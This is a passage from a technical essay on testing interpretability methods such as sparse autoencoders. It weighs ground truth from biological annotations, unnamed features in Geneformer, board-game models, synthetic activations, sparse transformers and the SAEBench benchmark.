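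The neglected genes also differ biologically from the well-studied ones. Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020) found in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer* that poorly studied genes are more likely to be specific to primates. A model might represent such genes well, but its features for them would score poorly against the labels.

These figures are for human genes and mostly for the Gene Ontology. The skew is probably milder for domain labels in Swiss-Prot, because curators can apply the label for a known domain to similar sequences in many species. It is probably worse for binding sites, which are harder to infer without an experiment.

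### Whether biological categories are natural kinds

Philosophers of biology have long debated whether such categories exist in nature or only in our classifications. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré defends "promiscuous realism", the view that there are many legitimate ways to sort living things, that the best one depends on the purpose, and that the resulting kinds are real. One of his examples is the lily family, in which botanists included onions and garlic, though a cook has good reason to separate them from lilies.

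On this view, a protein model could sort enzymes in a way that helps it predict hidden residues while the Enzyme Commission sorts them in a way that suits chemists, and neither would be mistaken. A poor match between an SAE's features and the Commission's classes would then be weak evidence against the SAE. But pluralism also makes good matches easier to find, because a researcher with many legitimate schemes can keep trying until one fits. Anyone who accepts Dupré's view should therefore choose the scheme before looking at the features.

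Richard Boyd offers a more demanding realism in *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* (1999). He describes a natural kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of an underlying mechanism, which is why the category supports reliable predictions. Protein families fit this description well. Common ancestry and natural selection preserve a family's fold, key residues and often its function, and leave traces in the sequence that a model can learn. Isomerases fit less well because enzymes with unrelated structures can catalyse the same type of reaction.

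Boyd's account is more useful for designing a test, because it suggests which labels a sequence model is likely to learn. *RumiFold* reports that an SAE trained on the activations of an existing protein model had a dedicated feature for 37 of 179 domain, repeat and motif concepts (21%), compared with 17 of 141 binding-site concepts (12%) and 7 of 69 active-site concepts (10%). This is roughly what one would expect if shared ancestry made a category easier to learn than shared chemistry, but active sites are also small and rare, which might be enough to explain the difference.

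People write text using the same human categories they use to label it, so there is good reason to expect a language model to represent nouns or countries more or less as people do. The objection is more serious for biology, because nothing about a protein depends on where a curator decides that a domain ends. But an experiment can show that a biological label is wrong. It can test whether a residue binds zinc, for example, whereas the only way to check whether a sentence is rude is to ask more people. The best biological labels for testing interpretability methods are probably those that record a physical fact about particular residues, even though curators still chose which facts to record.

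### Ranking two methods with incomplete labels

A testbed can be useful even if every score is too low, as long as it ranks methods correctly. Whether the ranking is correct depends on where labels are missing and how researchers score the methods.

The simplest assumption is that every true site has the same chance of a label. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call this "selected completely at random". Under this assumption, missing labels multiply every feature's precision by the same factor and leave recall unchanged on average, so the order on either measure is safe. The same is true of AUROC, the ranking score from the attention study. Jain and colleagues show that

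$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - \alpha/2}{1-\alpha}$$

where α is the share of true sites among the unlabelled residues. A higher measured value always means a higher true value. In the zinc case α is only 0.004, so the correction is tiny. (AUROC has its own weakness with rare sites, since a feature can score close to 1 despite many false alarms.)

F1 is less safe, because it combines a number that shrinks with one that doesn't. The table compares three features on the invented zinc data. In the last column, 50 of the 100 sites are in well-studied families, where curators have labelled 90% of the sites, and 50 are in obscure families, where they have labelled 30%. The total is still 60 labels.

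| Feature | True F1 | Measured F1, labels missing at random | Measured F1, labels concentrated in well-studied families |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90 sites, spread evenly, plus 10 errors | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| B: 80 sites, spread evenly, no errors | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| C: 50 sites, all in well-studied families, no errors | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

When labels are missing at random, B overtakes A, because F1 gives more weight to precision as labels become scarcer. The ranking changes only when the two are close. *Towards Improved Illicit Node Detection with Positive-Unlabelled Learning* (2023), a paper on criminal blockchain transactions, describes a substitute for F1 that divides the square of recall by the share of cases flagged. This measure gives 81 for A and 80 for B, which restores the true order.

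Feature C is a bigger problem because it misses half the sites but still comes out well ahead when the labels are concentrated where it fires. The substitute score also wrongly puts C ahead, at about 113. Cases like this may be common, since *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) states that labels are not missing completely at random in most real-world problems.

A ranking is fair as long as curators have labelled the same share of each method's correct hits, even if the labels are not completely random. In the last column, the labels are heavily biased towards well-studied families, but A and B score just as they did before because both fire evenly across the two halves. When the shares are equal, precision and recall each rank the methods correctly, and F1 does too unless the methods are close.

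This objection probably doesn't undermine InterPLM's comparison of SAE features with neurons. The features covered far more concepts than the neurons did. Missing labels could explain much of that gap only if the neurons' correct hits fell mainly on unlabelled sites, and there is no obvious reason they would. Missing labels would be a much bigger problem for a comparison between an SAE trained on human proteins and one trained on microbial proteins, because each might do best on the kind of protein it was trained on, and curators have not labelled the two kinds equally.

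The condition clearly fails for methods that learn from the labels. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) train part of an SAE to predict annotations, and report that its features match biological concepts better than those of earlier SAEs. Such features may be useful for steering a model, but the training also rewards them for not activating where annotations are missing. A score against similar labels therefore favours them over the features of an ordinary SAE, regardless of which describe the protein model better.

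Researchers can partly check the condition by grouping proteins by their number of annotations and comparing the methods within each group. *Phylogenetic Profiling*, a study of gene function prediction, tests whether its main conclusions hold when missing annotations are not counted as negatives. A more direct solution would be to draw a few hundred proteins at random and have experts label every instance of a few well-defined concepts, using experiments when the sequence is inconclusive. An absent label would then be a real negative for those proteins and concepts, so the ranking of methods would not depend on assumptions about which labels are missing.

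## The objection that models may use concepts biologists lack

More curation could eventually give every zinc-binding site a label, but curators can't label a concept that no biologist has. If a model predicts better than experts do, its most useful variables may be ones that no database names. Goodfire presented this as a promise when it announced a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, saying that models of the genome may capture patterns "beyond current human understanding". But it is a problem for a testbed, because existing labels can't distinguish a new concept from noise. Suppose one method recovers 60 familiar variables from a model, and another recovers 40 familiar ones and 40 new ones. The first method would score higher against existing labels, and the second method's score would be the same if its 40 new variables were noise.

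In most areas, models are probably not very far ahead of biologists, which limits how much this objection matters now. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review, reports that protein models tracked the measured effects of mutations consistently but only moderately on ProteinGym, a collection of more than 200 experiments. Gujral, a researcher quoted in MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, expects to learn new biology from looking inside models once they "get a lot more powerful". But a model can use a variable unfamiliar to experts without outperforming them overall, and Geneformer already has thousands of features that match nothing in the databases.

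### Tracing every feature in one layer

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov switched off Geneformer's features one at a time and recorded which features in later layers changed. He traced only 30 features per layer, chosen from those with the most annotations, so he could not have found an important feature that had no annotations. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), he therefore traced every feature in one layer.

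The layer had 4,065 features that fired often enough to study. Kendiukhov set each one to zero in 20 K562 cells and measured how the SAE features in three later layers changed from their normal activity. He counted a causal edge wherever a later feature changed by more than half a standard deviation in a mostly consistent direction. This gave 1,393,850 edges, an average of 343 per feature. They were spread very unevenly, and 72 features had more than 1,000 each. Eight of the 20 features with the most edges had no annotation in the Gene Ontology or two pathway databases. One of these, F4518, ranked third with 1,951 edges.

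The earlier sample had excluded such features by design. But 40% is not a high share, because 46% of all features in the layer had no annotation, so 20 drawn at random would include about nine unannotated ones. Kendiukhov's conclusion that unannotated hubs dominate the circuit is therefore too strong. In his data, annotated features are no better connected than unannotated ones. That is enough to support the objection, because a test limited to labelled features leaves out many that matter just as much.

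The number of edges is also a rough measure of importance. It counts effects on other SAE features, not on Geneformer's predictions. If a later SAE splits one variable into ten features, one effect can become ten edges. A strongly active feature may also disturb many later ones just because switching it off changes the activations a lot. Subtracting random directions of the same size would show how much of the count comes from size alone.

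A label also doesn't mean that anyone understands the feature. The fifth-ranked hub is labelled "Herpes simplex infection", which is odd because the leukaemia cell line presumably has no such infection. Whether a feature counts as unnamed also depends on who labels the features. Hu and colleagues' enzyme study used an SAE with 16,384 features, and agents running GPT-5 had written a detailed biological description of each one.

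### Telling a new concept from an artefact

An unnamed feature might be a new biological concept, or the SAE might have produced it by blending several variables, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's did. The feature might also be a real variable in the model that tracks how the data were collected, such as how much RNA a machine captured from each cell. For each of these three cases, the table gives the results one would usually expect from four checks.

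| What the feature is | Recurs when the SAE is retrained | Affects the model's output | Predicts something in new data | Passes a laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An artefact of the SAE | Rarely | Little | No | No |
| A variable that tracks data collection | Yes | Yes | Only in data collected the same way | No |
| A new biological concept | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The easiest way to check an unnamed feature is to retrain the SAE and see whether the feature recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run's SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to the average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group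 in almost none. Features in the smaller group often fired on fragments of words or on punctuation, and had little effect on the model's predictions. An unnamed feature that appears in only one run is therefore a poor candidate for a discovery.

Recurrence can be much lower than this. In a small model of patients' medical records, only 21% of features recurred across three runs, and *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) warns against treating individual features as robust biomarkers. Recurrence also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different numbers of activation vectors from the language model Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million. Only 2% of features had a strict match in the large run when the SAE was trained on 5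 million vectors, and 29% when it was trained on 50 million. Reconstruction and several other standard scores were already close to those of the large run at 5 million, so they did not reveal how few features matched.

Kendiukhov trained his Geneformer SAEs on 4.05 million vectors, and the exhaustive study reports no retraining from other starting points. The Gemma figures may not carry over, since his dictionary is about a quarter of the size and leukaemia cells vary less than web text. But it is unknown whether a second SAE would contain F4518, and testing this would take only computing time.

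A feature that fails to recur isn't necessarily noise, since different runs may divide the same structure differently. In that case, researchers should test all the dimensions the structure occupies instead of a single feature.

### Effects on the output

In his exhaustive study, Kendiukhov also tested how features affect Geneformer's output. He took 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones, seven of them unannotated, and amplified each up to fivefold in immature cells. All three features from the last layer shifted the output towards that of mature cells in every cell he tested, and the one that shifted it most was unannotated.

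This shows that an unnamed feature can affect the output in a consistent direction, but the shifts were tiny, at most about 0.0025 on a scale based on cosine similarity. The result is also close to what one would expect from the design, because almost no computation follows the last layer. Amplifying a feature there that is more active in mature cells should make the output look more like that of mature cells. In layer 11, after which more computation follows, all four features mostly shifted the output away from that of mature cells.

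He also switched off groups of three features, mostly with annotations for the same pathway, and found that the combined effect was only about 59% of the sum of their separate effects. Once two were off, switching off the third usually added very little. An unnamed feature's apparent influence might likewise come mostly from overlap with named ones. As a sharper test, researchers could switch off the named features that usually accompany it, then the unnamed one too. If the output barely changes further, the unnamed feature is probably a partial duplicate of the named ones.

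### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Predictions on held-out data are harder to find, but the company Prima Mente has made one prominent attempt. It trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human DNA, including the chemical marks (methylation) that help control genes. Some of this DNA came from the short fragments that dead cells release into the blood. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

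In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described what the classifier relied on. The researchers trained an SAE on Pleiades' last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's decisions. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

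They then tested the idea without Pleiades. Seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome gave 2,478 candidate predictors. They kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the data and fitted a simple formula to them. The idea held up on 25 people from a separate study, whose data had played no part in finding it. The formula had an AUROC of 0.78 on this group, compared with 0.55 for predictors based on methylation alone and 0.54 for those based on the types of cell the DNA came from.

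With only 25 people, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95. It overlaps the interval for methylation, which runs from 0.29 to 0.79, so fragment length may not be the better predictor. The formula scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset. Goodfire reads this as a sign that the signal could be specific to Alzheimer's, but a formula that fails on unfamiliar data would score about the same. Fragment length might also reflect a confounder, such as how laboratories handled the samples. Goodfire acknowledges this possibility and says that experiments would be needed to establish a biological mechanism. It is less cautious on its *Life Sciences* page, where it calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model.

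Even if the result holds in larger groups, it doesn't show a model using a concept that biologists lacked. Biologists already knew how to measure the length of a piece of DNA, and only the link to Alzheimer's was new. This also made the test easy to run, because the researchers could compute the length directly, without the model.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

A closer case comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without human games. They compared AlphaZero's activations along a line of play it preferred (**z**⁺) with those along a worse line (**z**⁻), and searched for a direction **v** that separates the two using as few neurons as possible:

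$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-} \ \text{ for every pair}$$

Two filters removed most of the directions they found. The first was for teachability. The researchers trained another network on example positions for a concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions involving that concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second was for novelty, meaning that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do, and it removed 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would remain.

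Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each had only 12 to 16 puzzles per stage, so the smallest gain was one puzzle. If each grandmaster had the same number of puzzles before and after studying the solutions, together they got 13 of 52 right before and 24 of 52 after.

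That is a fairly large improvement for players who had little left to learn from ordinary teaching. But answers were counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters may partly have learned to expect the kind of move AlphaZero tends to choose. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts would show how much of the gain was due to the concepts. The experiment is still decent evidence that people can test a concept from inside a network before anyone has put it into words. The 97.6% rejection rate is a reason to expect that most unnamed candidates in a biological model would also fail a demanding test.

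### Whether good predictors converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis gives some reason to expect that models use few concepts biologists lack. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models become more alike as they improve, because they are all learning to describe the same reality. If biologists' concepts also describe that reality well, good models should learn many of the same ones, and existing labels would cover much of what matters. This argument requires models to converge on human concepts as well as with one another.

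*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from science that models converge. It compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins by checking whether two models place the same inputs close together. Models that take in quite different data, such as text formulas and atomic coordinates, agreed noticeably. Protein sequence models agreed with protein structure models nearly twice as strongly as the best pairs of small-molecule models with different input types. Materials models that made better predictions were also more similar to the best model, but the study didn't show this trend for proteins. Models can also agree because their representations carry little information, as nearly all of them did on inputs very different from their training data.

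*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the general evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. The way researchers measure similarity has inflated some of that evidence. A popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall arrangement of the inputs in two models. If the activations are random and unrelated, with *d* dimensions in each model and *n* inputs, its expected value is roughly

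$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, two models with nothing in common would score about 0.5, and wider models would score higher. Measures based on each input's *k* nearest neighbours have a much lower baseline of *k*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of inputs. For ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, that is about 1%. Reporting only the best match among all pairs of layers also favours deeper models, because they have more pairs.

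Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and found that the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared, though models still agreed on which inputs are neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend, so global convergence remains an open question. Architecture also explains part of the similarity. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. These problems affect Edamadaka and colleagues' results less, because the team relied mainly on a local measure and compared only final layers.

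Even if two models had identical representations, researchers could extract different features from them. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same activations from a single model can learn largely different features. Kendiukhov reports that Geneformer and scGPT share many circuits, but he matched the circuits by their biological annotations, so the comparison can't show whether the models share any concepts that biologists haven't named.

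Evidence that models converge on human concepts is mixed. The Decoder describes research by McGrath and colleagues in which AlphaZero acquired concepts that human players use, starting with the value of the pieces, without seeing any human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, reports a different pattern in a chess transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, were typically about 80–85% accurate in early layers but only 50–65% in deep ones. The paper describes the deep layers as increasingly alien. A simpler explanation is that the network uses the human concepts early and then keeps only what it needs to choose a move.

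A model can also predict well using variables that are unfamiliar because they are wrong. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that predicted the paths of planets very accurately. When the researchers trained it further to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. An SAE might well find unnamed features in such a model, and those features could faithfully describe its computation without teaching anyone physics.

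Convergence is too uncertain to answer the objection, but researchers can check whether an unnamed feature also appears in a model with a different architecture and different training data. If it does, the feature is less likely to be an artefact of one SAE or one dataset.

### Testing a concept without a name

The proponents' strongest reply is that biologists can test an unnamed concept by experiment. For F4518, researchers could list the genes on which the feature is most active and use half of the knockdowns in the K562 data to work out which silenced genes make the activity of the listed genes rise or fall together. They would write down predictions for the other half and check them against the listed genes' measured activity. They shouldn't use the feature's own response as the outcome, because Geneformer computes it from the same measurements. For comparison, they would need groups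 of genes as active and as variable as the listed ones, since variability alone predicts so much in these data.

If the predictions held, the next step would be to silence the same genes in a different type of cell. A group of genes that kept responding together in a way no known pathway explains would be a biological discovery, even if no one could say what the genes have in common. According to *AI for Biologists*, researchers have already simulated gene deletions in Geneformer to pick treatment targets for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, and laboratory experiments then supported the targets. Those experiments tested the model's predictions, but not an interpretation of its features.

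The same procedure could rank interpretability methods. Researchers would draw perhaps 50 unnamed features at random from each method, register a prediction for each feature, and count how many came true. A prediction could fail because Geneformer is wrong about the biology, but that would affect all the methods, since they interpret the same model. The procedure would be slow and would work only for features that imply something measurable. But it could distinguish a method that finds 40 new variables from one that produces 40 features that are only noise, which an annotation score cannot do.

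## Other sources of ground truth: games, built-in features and labelled text

Biology can be the best place to test interpretability methods without complete labels or cheap experiments, as long as it does better than the alternatives. In a board game, a program can compute the true position after every move. Researchers can also generate artificial activations from features they chose, or build a network whose units they already understand. Text has more labels than proponents of biology suggest, and physics has exact equations.

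### Board games

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two models built like small language models, with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. One was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, the other on 16 million human chess games. Both learn to predict what comes next from only a list of moves. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and probes can recover the board position from its activations.

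This makes exact labels possible. Chess has 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, so there are 768 labels of the form "white knight on f3". Othello has two colours of disc and 64 squares, so it has 128. These labels are complete, which can't be assumed of Swiss-Prot's annotations.

Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs on these labels in two ways. Coverage finds the best-matching feature for each label and averages the F1 scores:

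$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(f_i, t;\, g)$$

Here *G* is the set of labels, *f*ᵢ is a feature, and *t* is the strength above which the feature counts as on. Board reconstruction measures how well the features together determine the position. The researchers kept features that correctly identified a particular piece on a particular square at least 95% of the time in 1,000 games, then used them to fill in the boards of 1,000 other games.

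The two scores can differ a lot. Suppose three features fire only when there is a knight on f3, but in different kinds of position, so that each catches a separate 30% of the cases. The best single F1 is 2 × 0.3/1.3 = 0.46. Together the features catch 90% of the cases, for an F1 of 0.95. The best results show a similar gap:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
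|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs recovered most of the position but often had no single feature for a given piece on a given square. Probes trained on the labels showed that the model's activations contained nearly all the information. InterPLM compared its features with single neurons, a baseline that features should beat, while probes estimate the most that features could recover. Dictionaries with 8,192 entries also scored better against the board labels than those with 4,096, even though the two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures of sparsity and how well they preserved the model's predictions.

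Even exact labels can use the wrong categories. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) recount in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the first researchers to study an Othello model looked for black and white discs and relied on nonlinear probes. Later researchers found that linear probes worked well if the labels were "my disc" and "the opponent's disc".

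He and colleagues report that their own SAEs found features of every type that probes had found, such as features for empty squares and for legal moves. This is easier than finding every feature of each type. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a 2024 report by Robert Huben and colleagues in which SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in an Othello model.

The board position is external ground truth, like a zinc-binding site. A model could encode the position without following the rules in any general way. Cao and colleagues describe an Othello model, trained on championship games, that predicted a move after one opening but did not predict it after another opening that led to the same position. When researchers replaced a small share of the model's moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can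 pass tests of legality and board decoding almost perfectly while probably memorising statistics of the move sequences.

Games therefore have the same gap between external and internal truth as biology, but their rules make claims about computation easier to check. He and colleagues traced how their model recognises that a disc has flipped. Three features, for three successive moves along a line, feed into a later feature that registers the flip when all three are present. Anyone can compare this with the rule for flipping discs. They traced this in particular positions and don't claim to explain the model in general.

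Researchers still use games in this way. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained SAEs on Maia-2, a chess model that simulates players of different skill levels, and tracked how well the features matched 93 labelled chess concepts, because reconstruction error alone doesn't show whether an SAE has learned chess concepts. Cao and colleagues compared how well eight types of SAE detect illegal moves, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next. The raw activations gave an AUROC of about 0.68, and the best SAE gave about 0.75.

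The main doubt about games is that the results may not apply to language models. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their scores cover only chess and Othello and may not generalise to other domains or models. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) raise the same concern in *SAGE*, which presents a method for evaluating SAEs on language models. A few hundred facts describe a board, and most of them recur across games. A language model probably represents far more properties, most of them rare. A method that handles 64 squares well could therefore fail on a language model.

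### Activations made from chosen features

Researchers can get internal ground truth without a network by generating activations from features they choose. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on activations generated from 3,200 such features. Three of the four types found only 7–9% of the features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

Much of this gap comes from how unevenly the features fired. The most common could be active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million, with the rest spread evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. For such a spread, the share of all activity that comes from features with a frequency above *p*₀ is

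$$\frac{p_{\max}-p_0}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}}$$

The most common 8% of features have frequencies from about 0.0286 up to the maximum, *p*ₘₐₓ = 0.0631, so they produce about 55% of all activity. An SAE that learned little besides these would already capture most of what a good reconstruction requires. The training objective barely rewards finding a feature that appears three times in a million inputs.

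The features in this test were unrealistically independent of one another. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a more realistic set of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The SAEs had 4,096 entries, fewer than the number of true features, as is probably also the case for SAEs trained on language models.

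No type of SAE recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones have to reconstruct the activations on their own, recovered the features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which pick dictionary entries one after another, reconstructed the activations well without learning the true features. SAEs on real language models show similar patterns, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take as a sign that their results transfer.

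They call the benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of directions. The benchmark's invented activations are built that way, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real network. Doing well is weaker evidence that a method works, since a real network may not store information this way. The invented activations also don't feed into a later layer, so researchers can check whether a feature has the right direction but not what it does.

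### A small language model with known units

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, try to combine known units with real text. They trained a five-layer language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. In their main model, only 8 of the block's 8,192 neurons can be active at once, so its output is

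$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i \in S} a_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad |S| = 8$$

where *S* is the set of active neurons, *a*ᵢ is the strength of neuron *i*, and **v**ᵢ is the fixed vector it adds to the output. The researchers can look up exactly which vectors make up any output, and these are what an SAE is supposed to find.

The neurons also appear to make sense individually. One responds to planning verbs and another to loud noises. The neurons scored 0.866 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts the stories about equally well.

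Korznikov and colleagues used the model to compare SAEs with transcoders. Both use a sparse dictionary, but an SAE reconstructs the block's output from the output itself, while a transcoder predicts it from the block's input. Each had 8,192 dictionary entries and could use 8 at a time, so the true vectors were a possible solution for both. The cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest direction in the dictionary averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

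Neither is a close match, since these cosines correspond to angles of about 45 and 62 degrees. But the closest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.24, so both methods did better than chance.

The transcoder might have scored higher because its design closely resembles the block it imitates. Korznikov and colleagues reran the comparison with 4 or 16 active entries and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity, and the transcoder always scored at least 1.5 times as high as the SAE. These tests only partly address the concern, because the transcoder still had the same basic layout as the block. The transcoder also receives the input, which determines the active neurons, while with the SAE they must be inferred from the output. This may be a legitimate advantage, since researchers studying a real model also have access to the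 input.

These eight vectors certainly produce the output, but single neurons may not be the right units for describing what the model computes, since a concept could be spread over several of them. Some evidence suggests that neurons are useful units. For 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the right next word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

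The model is also tiny, and Korznikov and colleagues say it can't handle abstract reasoning or world knowledge. Neurons in ordinary language models are also less strictly limited. To study the difference, the researchers trained a block of 1,024 neurons with no such limit to imitate one of the sparse blocks. Each neuron in the new block drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original ones. This denser block would be a harder and more realistic test for SAEs and transcoders, and the original neurons would still serve as a reference.

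The design isn't specific to text, so a protein model could be built the same way. It would have both known units and Swiss-Prot labels, so researchers could check whether the methods that match the most labels also recover the most units.

### Labelled text

Text does have some independent labels. Linguists have built treebanks, which are collections of sentences marked with their grammatical structure. There are also long lists of people, places and organisations, and databases of facts such as Wikidata. Like Swiss-Prot, most of these were made for purposes unrelated to interpretability.

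Some text labels are exact, such as the first letter of a word. Karvonen and colleagues use first letters in SAEBench to detect a fault called feature absorption. An SAE activates fewer features if its "mammal" feature stays off whenever a "pig" feature is active, since "pig" already implies "mammal". In the same way, a feature for words that start with S may fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. Someone who looked only at the words on which the feature fires would not notice the missing ones.

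What text mostly lacks is labels for the intermediate steps by which a model arrives at its next word. Supervised feature dictionaries are an attempt to supply them for one task at a time. Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe such a sentence: the name of the person who receives something, the name of the person who gives it, and the order in which the names first appear. The method approximates the model's activation on a sentence *p* as

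$$\mathbf{a}(p) \approx \bar{\mathbf{a}} + \sum_{i} \mathbf{u}_{a_i = v}$$

where **ā** is the average activation over all the sentences, and each **u** is a vector for one attribute having one value, such as "the receiver is Mary". The simplest way to estimate that vector is to average the activations over sentences in which Mary is the receiver and subtract **ā**.

Researchers can then replace Mary's vector with Anna's and see whether the model predicts "Anna". If it does, the vector controls the behaviour, and researchers can use it as a standard for how well an SAE's features do the same. Makelov and colleagues found that newer types of SAE were competitive with the supervised vectors, both at controlling the model and at keeping the attributes separate. SAEs did better here than on the board games, though this was a single task in a small model.

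Venhoff and colleagues extended the approach to Gemma-2-2B. They gave each vector its own weight because most attributes, unlike names, aren't simply present or absent. They also automated the search for the places in the network where each attribute matters, which previously required detailed knowledge of how the model performs the task. Researchers still choose the attributes, so the dictionary has no vector for any others the model may track. The method would suit biology well. Researchers could compute a vector for "binds zinc" in ESM-2 and check whether any SAE feature changes the model's predictions as effectively as that vector does.

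### SAEBench and its audit

SAEBench brings together eight measures, and most of them use labelled text:

- Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations.
- Automated interpretability measures how well another language model can describe the features.
- Feature absorption uses first letters.
- Sparse probing tests whether one feature, or a few, can identify properties such as a text's language or sentiment.
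- RAVEL tests whether features can change one fact about a city and leave the others alone.
- Unlearning tests whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology but keeps other knowledge.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two properties, such as profession and gender. It measures how much of the confusion disappears when researchers switch off the features most closely tied to gender.
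- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the features tied to one class, such as one profession, and measures whether the probe for that class suffers more than the probes for other classes.

RAVEL combines known facts with an intervention on the model, so it should be one of the more demanding measures. Researchers copy selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and ideally the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. In Korznikov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored 0.73 on RAVEL, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

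This is less damning than it sounds, because the rule allowed each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any useful one, but turning it by 37 degrees can raise its cosine with the useful one to 0.6. SAEs with completely fixed random directions scored lower, at 0.57–0.62, so learning the directions does help, but these scores are still uncomfortably high. *RumiFold* found a much wider gap between trained and untrained dictionaries on protein labels, but its untrained dictionary had learned nothing, whereas the SAEs with fixed directions could still learn when to use them.

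In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, which he had helped create. He reran its measures with different random seeds, tracked them during SAE training and, where possible, compared them with how well the SAEs recovered true features on SynthSAEBench.

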